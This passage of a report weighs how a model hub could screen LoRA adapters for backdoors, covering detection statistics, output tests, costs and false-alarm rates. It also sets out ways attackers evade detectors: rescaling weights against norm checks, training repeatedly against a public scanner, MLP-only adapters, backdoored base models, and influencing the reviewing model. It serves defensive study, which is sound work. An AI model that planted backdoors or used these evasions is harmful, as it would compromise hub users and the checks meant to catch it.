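Some of Lelle's own figures support this concern. Three of the adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained on only 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. They had no working backdoor, since the trigger got no more hostile messages past them than past a clean filter. But they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the threshold of 1.052. The adapter with 10 poisoned examples scored as high as one with 25 (1.111), whose backdoor worked every time.

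The statistic must therefore respond to some effect of the poisoned examples that occurs even without a backdoor. A hub might want to catch failed attacks too, but the poisoned examples were hostile messages with the wrong label, and honest datasets also contain wrong labels. Lelle had no clean adapters trained on accidentally mislabeled data, so nobody knows whether the detector would flag such adapters.

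The same question applies to the perfect scores of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. They don't report how often the triggers worked, so some adapters trained with 1% poisoned examples may have had no working backdoor. They also list the datasets used to train the clean adapters but not those used for the backdoored ones. If the two groups learned different mixes of tasks, the detector could have been distinguishing the tasks instead of detecting backdoors.

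The two studies also reached different conclusions about what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration in a few patterns was informative and that the norm was nearly useless. Lelle found the opposite on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the norms worked best and several measures of concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as one dominant pattern. The adapters differed in the task, the hidden response and the matrices they changed, so both findings may be correct for the adapters tested. A hub that receives both kinds couldn't rely on either statistic alone.

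Backdoored and clean adapters can even differ in the opposite direction from the one expected. Lelle tried an established test called STRIP, which adds random text to an input that contains the trigger. A backdoored model's answers are supposed to stay unusually stable, because the trigger dictates them. Among the six adapters tested, the clean ones were more stable. The AUC was 0.0, meaning that the test separated the two groups perfectly but would have labeled each group wrongly.

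A detector can also miss a backdoor if it reads the wrong matrices. Lelle ran a backdoored filter and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean filter. Replacing the outputs of one of the MLP matrices in four middle-to-late layers reduced the trigger's success from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the value projections, which belong to attention, never reduced it below 47%. This compared only two adapters, but it suggests that a backdoor can work mainly through the MLP. *PEFTGuard* and the detector with 20 statistics read only attention updates, so they would have nothing to measure if an attacker trained an adapter that changes only the MLP.

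None of these experiments included an attacker who knew the detector and tried to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could spread the backdoor over more patterns or projections, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

Norms are even easier to manipulate. The formulas in both studies use BA, but the adapted model uses BA multiplied by α/r. If an attacker halves every number in B and doubles α in the configuration file, the measured norm halves but the model behaves exactly as before. A hub could prevent this by including the scaling factor in its calculation. The trick wouldn't affect the shares, the entropy or the kurtosis, because they don't depend on the overall size of the update.

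An attacker could use a behavioral test to train an adapter that passes it. The base model is public and the output comparison takes only twelve runs, so an attacker could repeat it during training and add examples without the trigger until the probabilities that reveal the backdoor return to normal. Bulut did not test whether this would work or how much it would weaken the backdoor.

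## What would a hub need in order to screen every adapter?

A hub could easily pay for the computing. For less than $20,000, it could calculate weight statistics for 300,000 adapters, compare each one's outputs with its base model's, and have a language model read the results. It would have more trouble finding clean adapters for comparison and learning what each adapter is supposed to do. The biggest obstacle is false alarms, because backdoored adapters are probably so rare that even a good detector would flag hundreds of clean ones for every backdoored one.

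The 300,000 is a working figure for the hundreds of thousands of adapters on Hugging Face.

### The files and the configuration

A hub would start with checks that need no new research. It would accept adapter weights only as safetensors and refuse repositories that also contain a pickle copy. This rule would have kept out test-lora-weights, the fake adapter of May 2026, because both of its weight files were in pickle format. The hub would also reject weights containing infinities or "not a number" values, which the safetensors loader lets through, and compare any chat template in the repository with the base model's.

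Next, the hub reads the rank r, the scaling constant α and the list of changed layers from the configuration. The publisher writes that file, but the hub can check the rank against the matrix A, which has r rows, and the list of layers against the names of the arrays. The scaling constant appears only in the configuration, but the loading software uses the same value, so an attacker gains nothing by lying about it.

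Some adapters don't follow the standard formula. One variant of LoRA divides α by √r instead of r. Another, DoRA, rescales the adapted matrix with an extra learned vector, so the change is not just BA. The hub would need code for each variant it screens and would have to list the rest as untested.

### The base model

Because an adapter's effect depends on its base model, a test result applies to a pair of files. The hub therefore has to find the base model that the configuration names and compare its hash with that of the original developer's version. Lelle assumes that attackers can't alter the base model, because anyone can verify it this way. On a real hub, the check can fail for several reasons:

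| Base model | Difficulty | What the hub can do |
|---|---|---|
| not named | many models have matrices of the same shapes | narrow down the candidates by shape, then ask the publisher |
| private, or a folder on the publisher's computer | the hub can't run it | list the adapter as untested |
| quantized, meaning stored with fewer bits per weight | its hash differs from the original's | quantize the original the same way and compare, or treat the copy as a separate base model |
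| itself a fine-tune | it may have its own backdoor | screen it first, along with every model it descends from |

Quantized copies are common. Lelle trained adapters on a pre-quantized version of Qwen from Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, so screening even these research adapters would require what the third row lists.

A fine-tuned base model is the most serious case. If it contains a backdoor, the output comparison finds nothing, because the base model and the adapted model behave the same way. An attacker could publish a backdoored chat model and a harmless adapter for it, and the adapter would pass. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights all differ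 from the originals, so a hash can't confirm that nothing else has changed.

The owner of a base model can also replace it after the hub has tested an adapter for it. The hub would have to record the exact version of the base model it used and repeat the test when the model changes.

### Weight statistics and reference adapters

The hub can now calculate the singular values of each update, which give four of the five statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used. It doesn't need to write out the full matrix ΔW. A QR factorization splits a thin matrix into a factor Q, whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and a small square factor R. The hub factorizes B and the transpose of A, which is A with its rows and columns swapped:

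B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, so BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ and Q₂ᵀ doesn't change the singular values, so BA has the same singular values as R₁R₂ᵀ, which is only an r × r matrix. The hub multiplies these singular values by α/r to account for the scaling.

Ignoring constant factors, the two factorizations take (d + k)r² operations. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix at rank 16, that is about 2 million. Working on the full matrix would take about 4096³, or 7 × 10¹⁰, more than 30,000 times as many. A rank-16 adapter that changes all seven matrices in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 blocks takes about 670 million operations. This is consistent with Lelle's measurement of less than a second per adapter on one processor core, for norm statistics on a smaller model. Kurtosis takes more computation because it depends on the individual entries of ΔW. Computing them takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations per adapter,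 which is still feasible.

These numbers are hard to interpret without clean adapters for comparison. Doubling the rank changed Lelle's statistic far more than poisoning did, so a hub would need a separate reference set for each base model and rank. With 500 adapters per set, as in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, a hub would need 14,000 clean adapters to cover seven popular base models at the four most common ranks.

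Training all 14,000 adapters would not take very much compute. Lelle trained each adapter for 200 steps with 16 examples per step. If each example has 200 tokens and training takes six operations per weight per token, one adapter for a 7-billion-weight model requires 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, one graphics card would need about four and a half minutes per adapter, or roughly 1,050 hours in total. Many real adapters train for much longer, so the hub might need ten times as many hours.

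The difficulty is making the reference adapters resemble what people upload. Bulut trained them with the same settings as the adapters under test and did not try others, but a hub doesn't know what settings a publisher used. About 7% of the adapters in Kliukovkin's survey had an unusual rank. At that rate, a hub with 300,000 adapters would have 21,000 without a matching reference set, and an attacker could make sure theirs had none by choosing an unusual rank such as 17.

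More reference adapters don't always help. Poisoning raised Lelle's statistic by about 4.2 times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, but by only 0.26 times on the 7-billion-weight model. Lelle concluded that adding clean adapters for the larger model would only raise the threshold and make the detector miss more poisoned adapters.

Existing uploads would make a more realistic reference set. If only one in 10,000 has a backdoor, the backdoored ones would hardly affect the averages. But a few authors make a large share of all adapters, so the hub would have to limit how many it takes from each.

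### Comparing outputs

Bulut's output comparison used tasks that suited the backdoor being tested, but a hub doesn't know what to look for. However, each run takes so little compute that the hub can ignore the model card and run every adapter on a broad set of texts, including code, e-mails and medical questions.

A hub should also test adapters that can use tools. Red Hat recommends testing them with prompts that should not trigger a tool call, prompts with confidential-looking content, and canary inputs, which are planted data that should never appear anywhere else. It also points out that a good score on an adapter's intended task does not show that the adapter is secure.

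The hub then has to decide which differences are acceptable, since fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs. Bulut gave the reviewing model a statement of the adapter's purpose that included the sentence "It should change nothing else." A company that orders an adapter can write such a statement itself, but on a hub the publisher would write it, and a dishonest publisher could list the backdoor as a feature. That would have prevented nearly every correct flag in Bulut's experiment.

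A hub could reduce this problem by displaying the statement next to the files and adding rules that no publisher can remove, such as a ban on sending data to addresses the user did not choose. An attacker would then have to announce the behavior or break a written rule. The hub would have clear grounds for removing a backdoored adapter, although backdoors would be no easier to detect.

The hub's hardware also matters. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that stays dormant on an Nvidia graphics card but, with the same weights, runs a shell command on an Apple chip. The behavior depends on tiny differences in how the two chips calculate. CertiK advises testing a model on the machine that will run it, but a hub serves users with all kinds of machines, so it could only test on several common ones.

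### Escalation

Suspicious-looking adapters would go on to slower tests. Lelle's prefix test is one option for filters, and it can reveal roughly what the trigger is, while a weight statistic only indicates that something is unusual. Other adapters would need a program that searches for triggers, or an AI agent that can inspect the weights and run the model. But if an agent gave no verdict on nearly every clean model, as GPT-6 Astra did when it looked for Microsoft's Lazarus edits, the hub would need another way to clear those models.

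An attacker might also target the reviewing model. The model reads a page that a script computes from the attacker's weights, and Bulut did not test whether an attacker could use those weights to influence the model's verdict.

A person should make the final decision based on evidence that others can reproduce, ideally an input that makes the adapter misbehave in an isolated environment. An unusual statistic isn't enough to accuse a publisher of sabotage.

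### What the computing would cost

A model performs about two operations per weight for each token it processes, or 1.4 × 10¹⁰ for a model with 7 billion weights. The table assumes that every adapter modifies a model of this size, and that a graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations per second (about a tenth of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100) and costs $3 an hour.

| Check | Work per adapter | Total for 300,000 adapters | Cost |
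|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 1 second on one processor core | 83 core-hours | a few dollars |
| Output comparison | 12 runs of 500 tokens | 70 card-hours | $210 |
| Output comparison with ten times as many texts | 120 runs of 500 tokens | 700 card-hours | $2,100 |
| Prefix test | 1,260 runs of 100 tokens | 1,470 card-hours | $4,400 |
| Review by a language model | 8,500 tokens in, 299 out | 2.6 billion tokens in, 90 million out | $15,000 |

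The prefix test combines 21 prefixes with 60 hostile messages. The token counts in the last row are the medians for Bulut's main reviewer. Bulut doesn't give a price in dollars, so the $15,000 is an estimate based on assumed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Bulut collected 3,012 reviews in 3.6 hours, and at that pace 300,000 would take 15 days.

The hub could halve the work of comparing outputs by running each base model once and saving the results. It should also sort the adapters by base model, because loading a new base model may take longer than the test itself. Reading the adapters from storage means moving about 50 terabytes if each is the size of the median adapter file for an 8-billion-weight model. The true cost could easily be several times higher than these estimates, but a company that hosts three million models could still afford it.

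### How many alarms would be false

Nobody knows how many adapters have a backdoor. Suppose 30 of the 300,000 do, and the detector has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 2.2%. These are Bulut's rates for detecting backdoors from the weights of full fine-tunes of a small model. The output comparison did about as well on adapters.

True alarms: 30 × 0.85 ≈ 26

False alarms: 299,970 × 0.022 ≈ 6,600

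Only about one alarm in 260 would be real. If checking each alarm takes an hour, one person would need about four years to check them all. Proving that an adapter has no hidden trigger could take much longer.

For half the alarms to be real, the hub could have only about 26 false ones. That requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 11,800, which is 260 times lower than 2.2%. The next table shows the share of alarms that would be real at different rates, still with 85% of backdoors caught:

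| Backdoored adapters among 300,000 | False positive rate 2.2% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1 in 11,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 8% | 50% |
| 300 | 4% | 46% | 91% |

Showing that a detector is this accurate would take a very large test. A detector with a false positive rate of f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of passing n clean adapters without a false alarm. For f = 1/11,800, this chance falls to 5% at about 35,000 adapters, so a hub would have to test that many without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1/11,800. With one false alarm, it would need to test about 56,000. Bulut's largest group of clean models of one kind had 320.

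The hub could test for false positives on the 35,000 adapters without proving that they are clean. Nearly all ordinary uploads presumably are, and if the detector flags none of the 35,000, it has flagged none of the clean ones among them. The adapters would have to come from many publishers, and none could have been used to develop the detector. The hub would also have to measure the true positive rate on backdoored adapters it made itself, since a detector that never flags anything would pass the false positive test.

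Requiring two tests to agree before flagging an adapter would reduce false alarms. If both had Bulut's rates and their errors were independent, about 22 true and 145 false alarms would remain. Real tests probably make some of the same mistakes, because both may flag an unusual but harmless adapter. Lelle instead flagged an adapter if either of two detectors did, which catches more backdoors but also raises more false alarms.

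New uploads are easier to handle than the backlog. Ali and Case's survey covered about 2,500 new models a day. If one in eleven is an adapter, as in the hub's whole collection, a detector with a 2.2% false positive rate would raise about five false alarms a day. A small team could check these, but if one adapter in 10,000 has a backdoor, the team would see a real alarm only about once every seven weeks. After 260 false alarms in a row, staff may well dismiss a real one.

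### Attackers who test before they publish

All these figures are based on the assumption that attackers don't react to the scanner. In Lelle's threat model, the attacker can test an adapter on any input before publishing it. If the scanner were public, the attacker could also check whether the adapter passes the scan.

If the scanner catches 85% of backdoored adapters and each new attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, or 56% for five attempts and 91% for fifteen. The adapter Red Hat studied took six and a half minutes to train on a consumer graphics card, so fifteen versions would take less than two hours. Since the random seed can affect Lelle's weight statistic more than poisoning does, an attacker could also train with several seeds and publish the version with the lowest score.

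A hub could make this harder by delaying its results, keeping some of its test texts secret and watching for accounts that upload many slightly different adapters. But attackers can easily change account names, as the one behind the fake Llama model did, and they can build their own copy of any published detector and practice on it. Secret test texts are probably the best protection, but every verdict reveals a little about them, so the hub would have to replace them regularly.

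An attacker could also upload a merged model to avoid a scanner that covers only adapters. The hub would then have to analyze full matrices, at 7 × 10¹⁰ operations each.

### Rescanning and appeals

A hub would have to test an adapter's weights at each commit, as Hugging Face does with its file scans. Otherwise an owner could publish a clean adapter, wait for it to become popular, and then replace it with a backdoored one. The Mir2k account did something similar with its chat templates, which it poisoned only after publishing its models.

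The hub should also repeat the tests when the detector improves, even if the files haven't changed. Rescanning everything takes little computing but could produce another few thousand false alarms. The hub should therefore record which versions of the adapter, base model and detector each result applies to.

Honest publishers would need a way to contest an alarm, but rerunning the same test would rarely help them. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, and each page got the same verdict both times. The reviewer flagged seven clean models, and it flagged five of them again when the statement of purpose was different. An appeal needs new evidence, such as the training data and settings.

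With these, the hub could retrain the adapter and publish its own copy. A poisoned dataset would reproduce the backdoor, but people could look for it in readable examples. Lelle's dataset had only 571 of them. For larger datasets, the hub would need automated help, which is still unreliable. Bulut cites an AI auditor that had access to the training data and could question both models. With its threshold set for 1% false positives on five benign fine-tunes, it flagged the model in 56.2% of its audits of eight harmful ones.

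Appeals also make it harder to keep the tests secret. A publisher can't answer an accusation without knowing what the hub found, but an attacker could use the same information to make the next upload harder to detect.

### Warn, delay or block

Blocking every flagged adapter would remove about 6,600 clean ones to stop 26 bad ones. Warnings do less damage, but if only one in 260 is justified, users will learn to ignore them, as JFrog said of the "suspicious" label on pickle files.

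A delay makes more sense for new uploads, which have few users. The automatic tests take seconds to minutes, so the hub could hold back each new adapter until they finish. Flagged adapters could wait a day or two for a closer look. At five false alarms a day, few publishers would notice. Holding back adapters already in use would break other people's software, so the hub could first ask the publisher for an explanation. It should block an adapter only after someone has reproduced the harmful behavior.

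The hub could also start with the most popular 1% of adapters, which account for nearly a third of downloads. Scanning those 3,000 adapters would produce about 66 false alarms, few enough to spend a day on each. Microsoft already limits a malware scanning service to high-visibility models in its Foundry catalog. This would protect many users but miss an attacker who builds an adapter for one company and needs only one download.

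Removing backdoors without first identifying them isn't a practical alternative yet. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a fixed direction. A general-purpose direction worked no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger did better, but a hub wouldn't know the trigger.

### Signatures and provenance

Hubs already have some tools for checking where a file came from. Hugging Face supports signed commits, which show that the holder of a particular key made a change. In June 2026, it introduced Trusted Publishers, which lets an automated build system, such as one on GitHub or GitLab, publish a model without a stored password (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

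Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, explains how Trusted Publishers work on package sites. A package's owner first tells the site which build process to trust. To publish, that process gets a signed token that identifies it from GitHub or a similar service. The site accepts the upload if the token matches the process the owner chose. The owner no longer has to store a long-lived password, so an attacker can't steal one.

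Model signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lets a publisher sign a list of file hashes so that users can later check that no file has changed since signing.

These tools would help against attackers who take over an account or imitate a well-known publisher. The fake OpenAI privacy filter could not have carried a valid signature from OpenAI, but this would have protected only users who checked for one. A signature establishes who published a file, not what the file does. Lelle's attacker could put a valid signature on the backdoored adapter, and so could an honest publisher who had unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

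Signed records would be more useful for screening if they described the training. Red Hat recommends recording who trained an adapter, on which base model and with which dataset, and signing that record. The hub could then identify the exact base model and more easily choose suitable reference adapters. The record could still be false unless it came from a training service that the hub trusts.

Companies can also protect themselves against changes made to an adapter after they approve it. Red Hat advises them to keep approved adapters in a private store and request each one by its hash. A system that fetches the latest version from a public hub at every start will install whatever the owner has uploaded.

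### Is it worth doing?

The best argument for screening is that nobody is looking for backdoors, so some attackers won't bother to hide them. Several people who uploaded malicious code in 2026 left it in plain text, and backdoors made by simple data poisoning often leave traces. Screening would also show how common weight backdoors are. If there is a 50% chance that a hub has one, and a search that would find it 85% of the time turns up nothing, that chance falls to 13%. A single confirmed case would give researchers a real example to study and let the hub search for copies.

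However, people may trust a passed test too much, just as many already find file scanners reassuring. If 30 of 300,000 adapters have a backdoor, the chance that a given adapter has one is 1 in 10,000 before the test and about 1 in 65,000 after passing it. Most of that safety comes from the rarity of backdoors rather than the test. A pass is almost no evidence of safety if the attacker practiced against the scanner, and a company with valuable secrets should worry about that kind of attacker. Such a company might skip its own tests because the hub had already done some.

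The risk of false assurance depends largely on how the hub presents the results, so a hub can avoid a green "safe" badge and still test adapters. It could start with its most popular adapters and new uploads, and show no labels until it knows how often the alarms are wrong. It could then publish a dated list of the tests it ran on each adapter and the kinds of backdoor they can find, and mark the remaining adapters "not tested".
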